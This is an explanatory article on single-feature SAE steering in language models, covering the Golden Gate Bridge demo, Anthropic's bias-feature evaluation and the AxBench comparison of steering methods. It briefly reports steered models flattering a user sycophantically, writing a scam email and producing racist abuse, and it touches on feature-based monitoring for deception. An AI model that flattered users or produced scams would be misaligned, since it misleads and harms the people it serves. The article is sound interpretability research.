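# Does steering a single feature of a language model change one property, and how can that be tested?

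## What single-feature steering is and what the claim asserts

Single-feature steering is a way to change what a language model writes by altering one component of the model's internal state while it runs. The components come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to express that state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and many features carry a short label such as "baseball" or "legal terms". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic. One of those features became famous because turning it up made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.

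Demonstrations like this one suggest that, in general, turning a feature up or down changes the property named in its label and little else. If that is right, a developer could look up a property in a list and adjust only that property. Testing this claim takes care because it combines several statements that can be true or false separately.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers, and each layer computes a change and adds it to the list. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations, and the running total across layers is called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the list has 512 entries. Later layers depend on what earlier ones have added. For example, *Talking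 Heads* traces cases in which early layers write information into a small subspace of the residual stream and later layers read it. Steering means changing the list partway through and letting the remaining layers run on the result.

Each layer also contains neurons. Each neuron computes a single number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. The first interpretability researchers studied neurons because they seemed the natural parts to study, and soon found some that respond to unrelated things, which they called polysemantic. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known example came from an image model, where a single neuron fired for the faces of cats and also for car fronts.

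The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network could represent more concepts than that by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This works only if few concepts are present at once, because otherwise the overlaps cause interference. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so the way to recover a concept is to look for its direction instead of a single neuron.

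That explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata, who helped to establish it, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, agree that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons have one dominant function but some are polysemantic. The dispute matters less for steering than it might seem, because most steering experiments edit the residual stream, where there was never much reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in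 transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The newer work does add neurons to the list of alternatives that an SAE feature has to outperform.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Write h for the activation at one layer and position. The SAE's encoder takes h and computes z, a list with one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D and adds a constant vector b, the bias. The result, b + Dz, comes close to h without matching it, and the leftover is the error e. So, exactly:

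h = b + Dz + e

Column j of D is the decoder direction d_j of feature j, and z_j is that feature's activation. Dz is the sum of the active features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

Training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty on the number or the size of the nonzero entries in z. Some error always remains because reducing it conflicts with reducing the penalty. Neither goal depends on what the dictionary entries mean. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, stress that a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the dictionary is unique or that its entries are the concepts anyone had in mind. They also point out that scale is ambiguous, since doubling the length of d_j and halving z_j leaves the sum unchanged. Setting a feature to 5 in two different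 SAEs may therefore produce edits of very different sizes.

The error is substantial in practice. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from a leading SAE of the time made the model about as good at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is rough because it relies on extrapolated scaling curves, but the error is still far too large to ignore when studying the effect of one feature among thousands.

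### Three ways to edit a feature

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the decoder direction d_j to the activation h, giving h + λd_j, where the experimenter chooses the coefficient λ. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses this form.

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a chosen value α, whatever it was before. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) encode h to get z, record the error e, overwrite the single entry z_j with α, decode, and add e back. They do this at every token, with values of α from 100 to 575.

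Ablation removes the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes zero-ablation, which sets z_j to zero, from mean-ablation, which sets it to its average on the task. It also steers by addition, but adds only a quarter of a standard deviation, at the last token of the prompt. "Steering" can therefore mean adding a small amount at one position or a large constant at every position, and results from one may not hold for the other.

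If z' stands for the feature activations after the edit, a single formula covers every case in which the error survives:

h' = h + D(z' − z)

Editing one feature leaves only one term in D(z' − z). Clamping adds (α − z_j)d_j, and zero-ablation subtracts z_j d_j. So all three interventions move the activation along d_j and differ only in how far. Where the feature is inactive, clamping it at α is the same as adding αd_j, and zero-ablation does nothing.

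Some experiments instead replace h with b + Dz', which throws e away. A constructed example shows the trouble. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, and that later layers treat the first as how formal the text should be and the second as how much it should concern sport. The bias is zero. The dictionary has three features:

- "formal", with direction (1, 0) and activation 2
- "baseball", with direction (0, 1) and activation 0
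- "match report", with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). If the true activation is (3.0, 1.8), the error is e = (0.4, 1.0).

| Edit | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.0, 1.8) | (2.6, 0.8) |
| "Baseball" clamped at 2 | (3.0, 3.8) | (2.6, 2.8) |
| "Baseball" ablated | (3.0, 1.8) | (2.6, 0.8) |
| "Match report" ablated | (2.4, 1.0) | (2.0, 0.0) |

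If the error is kept, clamping "baseball" raises sport by 2 and does not change formality. If it is dropped, sport rises by only 1 over the original and formality falls by 0.4, so an experimenter would report half the true effect on sport and a side effect on formality that the feature did not cause. Ablation results would be even more misleading. "Baseball" was inactive, so removing it should change nothing, but dropping the error lowers sport by 1, which makes the inactive feature look important.

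Using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline fixes the comparison in this toy case. In a real model, whose later layers are not linear, the experiment would instead measure the feature's effect inside a model damaged by the reconstruction.

The last row of the table shows an edit that keeps the error e but still moves both coordinates, because the "match report" direction overlaps both. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that an error-preserving edit can still push the activation to a value it would never take on ordinary text, and large values of α make this more likely. Ablating a feature also leaves in the model any part of the property that lies in e.

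### Where labels come from

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and researchers score the description by how closely the predictions match the actual activations.

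Cunningham and colleagues published the labels of the first five features in one of their dictionaries, without selecting the best ones. Three of these labels all sound reasonable, but their scores differ widely on a scale where 1 is perfect correlation. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is no better than guessing.

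Top-activating passages also give too favourable a picture of a feature, since they leave out the many places where it is weakly active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter protocol, which gives the labelling model up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test uses separate articles. It compares up to 50 active passages with 50 random inactive ones, and then with hard negatives, which are passages where this feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Two different language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's. Jørgensen and Hansen match features to the tags that users put on their Stack Exchange posts, without using a language model at this stage. They favour a feature that is active on most posts with a given tag and on few posts without it.

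Whichever method researchers use, a label of this kind summarises which inputs make the encoder give the feature a nonzero activation. Steering uses the decoder direction, and its effect depends on how later layers respond to that direction. Training ties the encoder and decoder together only through reconstruction. Shone and Dunlap show how far a label and a steering effect can diverge, although their example is a neuron and not an SAE feature. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated questions, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's machine-written label, which is meant to describe when it fires, doesn't mention the name John.

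### The claim in four parts

The claim that one feature controls one property comes apart into four statements:

1. The label predicts when the feature is active.
2. Steering the feature changes the labelled property.
3. Steering the feature changes little else.
4. One feature does this as well as the alternatives do.

Even an excellent label can fail to predict when a feature is active, because a label that fits every passage where the feature is active may also fit many where it is not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on an SAE with a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages,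 and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of those that did activate it, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. The shares of features that failed are small, though the test excluded features that were rare or that needed a long context.

One known cause is absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a general one. A "math" feature may be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. These gaps interfere with ablation more than with clamping. An experimenter can clamp an inactive feature and still get its full effect, but ablating the "math" feature on a passage about algebra would have no effect because the feature is already inactive.

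The statement about the labelled property concerns the on-target effect, and testing it requires measuring that property in the output. In an early example, Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes. The token whose score fell most was the "s" that follows an apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives, as one would expect from the feature's label.

The same experiment shows why off-target effects need measuring too. About 12,000 other tokens also lost some score, and the published chart omits drops below 0.1. Nobody had set a standard in advance for whether that counts as "little else". Specificity is the ratio of the on-target effect to the off-target effects, so it depends on which other properties the experimenter checks. Almost any feature looks specific if that list is short. Editing one feature also understates a concept's role if the dictionary splits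 the concept over several features, as it did with apostrophes (the "ll" in "we'll" and the "t" in "don't" have separate features). An absorbing feature represents a general property as well as its own, so editing it affects both.

The last statement compares steering along d_j, the direction every single-feature edit moves in, with steering along other directions in the same space. One alternative is difference-in-means, the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. In some published comparisons, it has steered better than SAE features. A feature could therefore pass the other three tests and still fail this one. The dictionary would still have a use, because an SAE supplies candidates for properties nobody has thought to look for, while difference-in-means requires somebody to choose the property and gather examples first. Lamsiyah and colleagues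 consider the case for SAEs strongest in that kind of reuse and discovery, and recommend trying direct methods first when the target is already known.

### Controlling a model and explaining it

Even if all four statements hold for a feature, the unedited model may not use that feature to produce the property. The claim that it does is a stronger one, about what explains the property, and successful steering is weaker evidence for it than one might think.

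*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how an edit can succeed through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Its example is a model whose activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and whose output is the sum of the second and third coordinates. The output is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate also differs between A and B, but it does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs.

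If we copy A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) divided by √2, which is halfway between the first two coordinate axes, into B, then B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output changes from 0 to 1. B now behaves like A, although its third coordinate hasn't changed. A feature with this direction would be active on A and inactive on B, and steering it would switch the output as we would expect from its label.

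Ablation does not expose the problem either. Removing the feature from A gives (1, −1, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0, as though the model had needed the feature. The problem appears only when an experimenter edits the coordinates separately. Copying the third coordinate from A to B produces the whole effect, and copying the first or second does nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not suggest that trained SAEs generally fail this way.

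Conversely, a model may use a feature even if ablating it changes nothing, because another route may be enough to produce the same answer.

Jørgensen and Hansen put more trust in steering because it is a causal experiment, whereas labels drawn from activating texts can shift with the dataset. They argue that successful steering would confirm something like the "ground truth" label of a feature. This seems right for the effect of pushing along d_j, and it is an advantage over a label that nobody has tested on outputs. But the argument does not extend to the model's ordinary behaviour, when nobody clamps the feature at 300. The difference may not matter to a developer who wants a chatbot to write about baseball, but it would matter to an auditor who finds a feature labelled "deception" active during a conversation. If clamping the feature made the model lie, the auditor would know that the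 direction can produce lies, but not whether the model had been lying before the feature was clamped.

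## Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge feature and 29 features for social bias

The idea that one feature controls one property became well known mostly through two Anthropic studies of Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton and colleagues clamped one feature at a time and compared the model's answers before and after. That October, a team with several of the same members ran the same tests on each of 29 features from the same dictionary. Single-feature steering had looked precise in the first study, but the second found side effects that nobody had predicted from the features' labels.

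### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's features activated at least once on a sample of ten million tokens. Even these are too many to read through, so they usually wrote a short prompt about the concept they wanted and looked at which features were most active on it.

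The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next most active were features for the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Even a phrase this concrete activates several related features, and steering one of them leaves the others unchanged.

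There is good evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's label is correct when the feature is strongly active. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It also activates on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. They offered this test only as a basic check, because they had found no good way to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label.

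The researchers measured how often the text fits the feature's label, the Golden Gate Bridge, when the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, rated about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations consistently scored high. Weaker activations scored lower, and some occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The paper calls this measure "specificity", but it covers only which text activates the feature, not how narrowly steering affects the model's output.

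The researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at every token to ten times the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data, and left the reconstruction error unchanged. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI and had none. With the feature clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's public summary. Anthropic then put a version of the steered model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

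Anthropic described the demo as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That fairly describes the edit but not its effect on the output, because the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question, relevant or not. If the property is "mentions the bridge", most of this counts as a very large on-target effect. But the model also stopped describing itself correctly and gave poor advice about the ten dollars, and the demo included no measurement of what else changed.

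One of the less famous demonstrations from the same dictionary work is better evidence. It steered a feature for errors in computer code, after the researchers had carefully checked what the feature covered. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but inactive on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. When they clamped it at three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they clamped it at minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. Because the edit worked in both directions, its effects are harder to dismiss as the result of pushing the model into an abnormal state. With a slightly different prompt, the negative clamp also made the model rewrite the code correctly, though the researchers warn that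 this depended on the prompt's details.

These experiments also tested a prediction that could have failed, namely that steering a feature would have the effect its label suggests. The labels came only from text on which the features were active, but the researchers steered the features in contexts where they were inactive. For example, they clamped a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The question gave no reason to mention a bridge, so the effect matched the label in a new context.

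Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a feature to a value outside its range in the training data to get an interesting effect. They suspected this was because they changed only one feature, while in ordinary text several related features are active together. If they are right, the model normally represents a property with a group of features, and a single feature needs an unusually extreme value to make up for the others. Most experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum in the training data, and the strength needed varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum, the model broke down and repeated the same token endlessly.

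### Objections to the demonstrations

Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because strong activations are rare. The median passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own rating, and the name fits fewer than 10% of the activations. Aizi estimated these figures by eye from a published chart, so they are rough.

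How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to mean little, and noted that the largest ones influence the model's behaviour most. Aizi accepts that a feature may still work for steering when clamped to ten times its maximum. But a monitoring system that shut a model down whenever the "code error" feature was active would raise many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss real errors. Ablation has a similar problem, because it also removes whatever the weak activations contributed. The ratings cover activations only between zero and the observed maximum, and the bridge experiment used ten times that maximum, so good ratings could not have guaranteed the experiment's result.

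A second objection, from Casper (2024) in *EIS XIII*, is that the researchers cherry-picked their examples. Casper wanted them to have fixed a list of edits in advance, perhaps borrowed from earlier work on editing models, and then tried to make those edits with SAE features. Casper also criticised the lack of a comparison with the many existing ways of changing a model's behaviour. Casper still thought the research useful as a proof of concept, and some of the replies defended it on the ground that nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a model this large.

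The request for a fixed list seems to me the more important of the two.

Researchers who can choose among millions of features, and use any prompt and steering strength, are almost certain to find some striking successes. Unless they also report how many attempts failed, readers cannot calculate a success rate. In one example, clamping a feature labelled "sycophantic praise" at five times its maximum made the model gush over a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". A commenter on Casper's post suggested running the steered model on an existing sycophancy benchmark, which would have shown whether the effect extended beyond that conversation.

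In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with difference-in-means steering in seven cases where feature steering had worked. They built each difference-in-means direction from the one or two examples that had led them to the feature. The two methods worked about equally well for gender bias and agreement. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only feature steering gave useful results.

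This comparison favours the features in two ways. In all seven cases, steering with the feature had already succeeded, and a direction built from one or two examples is bound to pick up incidental details of their wording. The researchers acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples. AxBench, a later benchmark, made that comparison systematically.

### The October test

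The second study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), answered part of the criticism. The researchers chose 29 features based on the text that activated them. They labeled the features before steering them, so the results could contradict the labels. Most of the labels concern social bias or politics, such as age stereotypes, racism, left-wing ideologies and opposition to abortion. The full list, in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024), also includes features for agreement, refusal and Asian food.

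The researchers ran two bias evaluations on the steered models. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, contains questions about people from different social groups and measures how far the answers follow stereotypes, with separate scores for nine kinds of bias. The other evaluation was a set of multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The researchers counted how often the model chose the anti-abortion or anti-immigration answer. To check whether steering had damaged the model, they also ran MMLU, which covers general knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research.

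The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20, a range they describe as arbitrary. MMLU accuracy held up between about −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The limits were the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers, and PubMedQA gave a similar result. These limits are approximate because they tested only nine factors between −20 and 20.

In the May paper, steering the "gender bias awareness" feature too strongly stopped the model from completing the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". At factor 0, the model offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he". At factor 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and explained that nursing had historically been a female-dominated field. At factor 12, it still wrote about gender, but it rambled about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

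The October study refers to the May paper for its method, and the two papers report very similar answers to the nurse prompt at a strength of 5, so their units are probably the same. If so, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, at ten times its maximum, was well outside the range in which the other features left the model's abilities intact. Two other demonstrations would also have been well outside that range. In one, the model wrote a scam email with a feature at a factor of 10. In the other, with a hate-speech feature at 20, it alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The bridge feature was not among the 29, so its own limit could be different.

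Later work suggests that a shared range should not be assumed. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 with publicly available SAEs. They reproduced basic steering, but found it sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context, and had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. Their results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the model and the SAEs are different. Anthropic tested only one layer, so it could not have seen any dependence on the layer.

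### On-target and off-target effects

Within the usable range, steering many of the features changed results on the evaluations one would expect. Raising the steering factor for "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. The same change for "left-wing political ideologies" reduced anti-abortion answers by 47 points and anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero. The researchers had not written the questions to suit the features.

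The "gender bias awareness" feature did less well. Anthropic found that raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. This effect is on target, but perhaps in the opposite direction from what the label suggests. Someone who wanted a less biased model could easily have turned this feature up. The label came from text that discusses gender bias, which doesn't show whether more of the feature means more bias or less. The result on the nurse prompt had already suggested that it means more, since the feature pushed the model towards the stereotype there too.

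The same change raised the age bias score by 13%. The feature is not necessarily active on text about age bias, so a developer could not have predicted this effect from its label. By these figures, the side effect was larger than the intended effect, but the gender and age scores come from different questions, so a point on one may not be equivalent to a point on the other.

The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature labeled as being about immigration increased them by only 3.9. A developer who relied on the labels to find a feature for controlling the model's answers on immigration would have picked the weaker one and overlooked one with more than five times the effect.

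In May, Templeton and colleagues wrote that a feature's effects might differ from what one would predict from its activations, but said they had seen no evidence of this. In October, Anthropic listed such a mismatch among its main lessons and concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

### The features that reduced bias

Two features with broad labels, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", gave the study's most encouraging result. Turning either one up tended to lower the bias score on all nine of BBQ's dimensions, most of all for age, disability and physical appearance. With "multiple perspectives" set to 5, the age score fell by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3% compared with the unsteered model. Turning up "multiple perspectives" did not reduce the model's accuracy on BBQ, whereas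 turning up "neutrality" reduced it slightly.

This is close to what a developer who wants a less biased model would hope to get from single-feature steering, but it is less informative as a test of whether a feature changes little else. A label as broad as "neutrality" covers all nine dimensions, so a change in any of them counts as on-target, and the experiment has few ways to detect a side effect. The researchers also singled out these two features after seeing the results. The appendix lists six features with labels about objectivity, political neutrality or balanced views, and two of those labels use nearly the same words in a different order.

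One of the political neutrality features raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic reads as neutrality on the issue. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points, more than the pro-life feature did. We would expect an even split from a balanced model, but a model that chose between two answers at random would also produce one. The stable MMLU scores make a general breakdown unlikely, but the model may still have stopped responding to the content of these particular questions.

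### What the grid adds to a demonstration

The unexpected results came to light because the researchers ran every evaluation on every feature. This gives a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each evaluation. If s(i, k, λ) is the score on evaluation k with feature i steered at factor λ, the entry for that feature and evaluation is

Δ(i, k) = s(i, k, 5) − s(i, k, −5)

The grid has 29 × 11 = 319 entries, one for each pairing of a feature with one of the nine kinds of bias in BBQ or the two political topics, not counting the two capability tests.

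Reading along a row shows how specific a feature is. The row for "gender bias awareness" contains the rise in age bias next to the rise in gender bias. Reading down a column shows whether the feature with the matching label is the best one for the job, and it was the immigration column that revealed the strength of the pro-life feature. A demonstration amounts to a single entry, usually without a number, and the person giving it decides which entry to show. However impressive the entry, it carries no information about the rest of its row or column. (A full design also needs features that ought to have no effect, and rules for choosing the columns.)

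In a grid of 319 entries, some will look remarkable by chance. Anthropic warns that its scores are noisy because it estimated each one from ten sampled answers per question. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 questions and the model is evenly split on each. The typical error for one question is then the square root of 0.25/10, or about 16 percentage points. Averaging over the 100 questions reduces this to 1.6 points, and the difference between two steering factors has an error of about 2.2 points. The immigration feature's 3.9 points would then be hard to distinguish from zero, while the pro-life feature's 21.6 would be far too large to be sampling noise.

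The researchers also stress that they examined only 29 of millions of features and used only a handful of evaluations. All 29 came from a search for features related to social bias and politics. Ordinary text often mentions these topics together, so side effects may be more common among these features than among features for chemical elements, for example. Multiple-choice questions test only a narrow part of what a model does. The steering applied to the user's question as well as to the model's answer, so some of the effects may come from a change in how the model processed the question.

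### The same side effects from prompting

Prompting provides a baseline for judging the side effects of steering. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, which told the unsteered model to take positions ranging from strong support to strong opposition. They then gave it the questions on both topics. The table compares the differences between opposing prompts with the two steering results. The last column divides the on-target change by the off-target change.

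| Change | On-target | Off-target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gender bias awareness" feature, −5 to 5 | Gender bias +10 | Age bias +13 | 0.8 |
| "Pro-life" feature, −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion +50 | Anti-immigration +21.6 | 2.3 |
| Prompt, generally for to generally against abortion | Anti-abortion +70.2 | Anti-immigration +35.2 | 2.0 |
| Prompt, strongly for to strongly against abortion | Anti-abortion +55.0 | Anti-immigration +7.6 | 7.2 |
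| Prompt, generally for immigration to cautious about it | Anti-immigration +47.6 | Anti-abortion +22.3 | 2.1 |
| Prompt, strongly for to strongly against immigration | Anti-immigration +48.8 | Anti-abortion +12.3 | 4.0 |

Anthropic called the two methods comparable in specificity, and the ratios for the moderate prompts are close to that of the pro-life feature. The strongly worded prompts look more specific, but their ratio of 7.2 depends heavily on the prompt in favour of unrestricted abortion rights. With that prompt, the model gave anti-immigration answers 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the milder version. Each position had only one prompt, so the difference could come from the strength of the view or from the wording. The researchers call this comparison preliminary.

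Even so, the pro-life feature's side effect probably comes from a link between abortion and immigration in the model itself, because prompts that tell the model in plain English to oppose abortion also make it more hostile to immigration. The model learned from text where those opinions often go together. A direction that faithfully captured opposition to abortion might therefore also shift the model's views on immigration, and a better dictionary would not necessarily separate the two. Whatever the cause, steering with this feature does not let a developer change one opinion and leave the other alone.

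The link between the topics does not explain why the immigration feature had so little effect on answers about immigration, which prompts shifted by nearly 50 points. Part of the explanation may be that the feature is narrower than its name. Durmus and colleagues discuss it as the feature for immigration, but their appendix describes it as immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers.

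## AxBench: single features compared with prompting, fine-tuning and supervised directions

Anthropic's comparison between SAE features and difference-in-means used directions built from only one or two examples, so it did not test difference-in-means with adequate data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran that comparison on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each, and included prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting steered best by a wide margin, and single SAE features were not competitive. This result bears most directly on the last of the claim's four statements, that one feature steers as well as the alternatives.

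### How the benchmark works

AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features, so every concept has at least one feature that ought to represent it. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's open Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia publishes machine-written labels for their features. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these labels and treated each one as a concept to steer towards. They worked at two layers in each of two chat models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

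A language model then wrote the 144 training texts for each concept by answering instructions. It worked the concept into the positive half, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", and wrote the negative half without it.

These are the five methods that matter most here:

- **Prompting.** A language model reads the concept and writes an instruction to bring it into every answer. This instruction goes in front of the user's request.
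- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation). This is a cheap form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additions to the model's weights on texts that contain the concept.
- **ReFT-r1.** Wu and colleagues introduced this method. It learns a single direction by gradient descent, with one training goal for detecting the concept and another for generating text that contains it.
- **Difference-in-means.** The direction comes from averaging over the positive and negative texts, with no further training.
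- **SAE.** The edit adds a multiple of the decoder direction of the feature whose label supplied the concept.

In the steering test, the model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary user requests. Methods with an adjustable strength run at 14 strengths. *AxBench* uses five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept and method, and the other five to compute the score. Jørgensen and Hansen mistakenly describe the benchmark as using one strength for all features, which would have seriously handicapped SAEs.

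### Turning three ratings into one score

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acts as the judge. It rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept is present (c), whether the answer relates to the instruction (i) and whether the text is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

Suppose steering has no effect and the model gives a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept. The answer is rated 2 for fluency, 2 for relevance to the instruction and 0 for the concept. The ordinary average of these ratings would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0.

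Jørgensen and Hansen give a contrasting example. A model with an "alcohol" feature turned up was asked for the French for "good evening". It answered "Bonsoir" and advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave the response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

The score therefore favors answers that do at least passably on all three criteria. An answer that discusses only the concept also scores 0. For example, when Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City. The answer clearly expressed the concept but had nothing to do with Montgomery.

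The instruction rating is more lenient than its name suggests, because the judge is told to rate only whether the answer is on the right topic. An answer can be wrong or unhelpful and still get a 2. The Golden Gate Bridge demo might have scored well on AxBench, since its advice to spend ten dollars on the bridge toll is fluent, mentions the bridge and is on topic.

When each rating is 0, 1 or 2, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because no score lies between 0 and 1, an average below 1 means that some answers scored 0. For an average of 0.165, between 8% and 17% of the answers must have scored above 0.

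### Results

The table gives the average over the four combinations of model and layer. The last column applies the calculation above.

| Method | What it changes | Average score | Answers scoring above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoRA | The weights | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one learned direction | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| Difference-in-means | Activations, along one averaged direction | 0.239 | 12–24% |
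| SAE | Activations, along one decoder direction | 0.165 | 8–17% |

Even with the strength tuned for each concept, steering with an SAE feature failed outright on at least five answers in six.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the order of the methods. Each method produced about 10,000 answers (five for each of 500 concepts at four sites), enough to measure a gap of 0.07 between two averages. But the gap between difference-in-means and SAE features is modest when they are compared concept by concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that difference-in-means won 58.7% of these comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win, so its wins exceeded its losses by 17 percentage points. ReFT-r1 won 81.8%, a margin of 64 points.

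The most informative comparison is between ReFT-r1 and the SAE. Prompting and LoRA work so differently from feature steering that a gap there could have many causes. ReFT-r1 makes the same kind of edit as the SAE method, adding a multiple of one fixed direction at one layer, and it scored more than three times as high. For most of these concepts, then, the same space contained a better direction than the SAE feature with the matching label, so the low SAE score does not show a limit on what a single direction can do.

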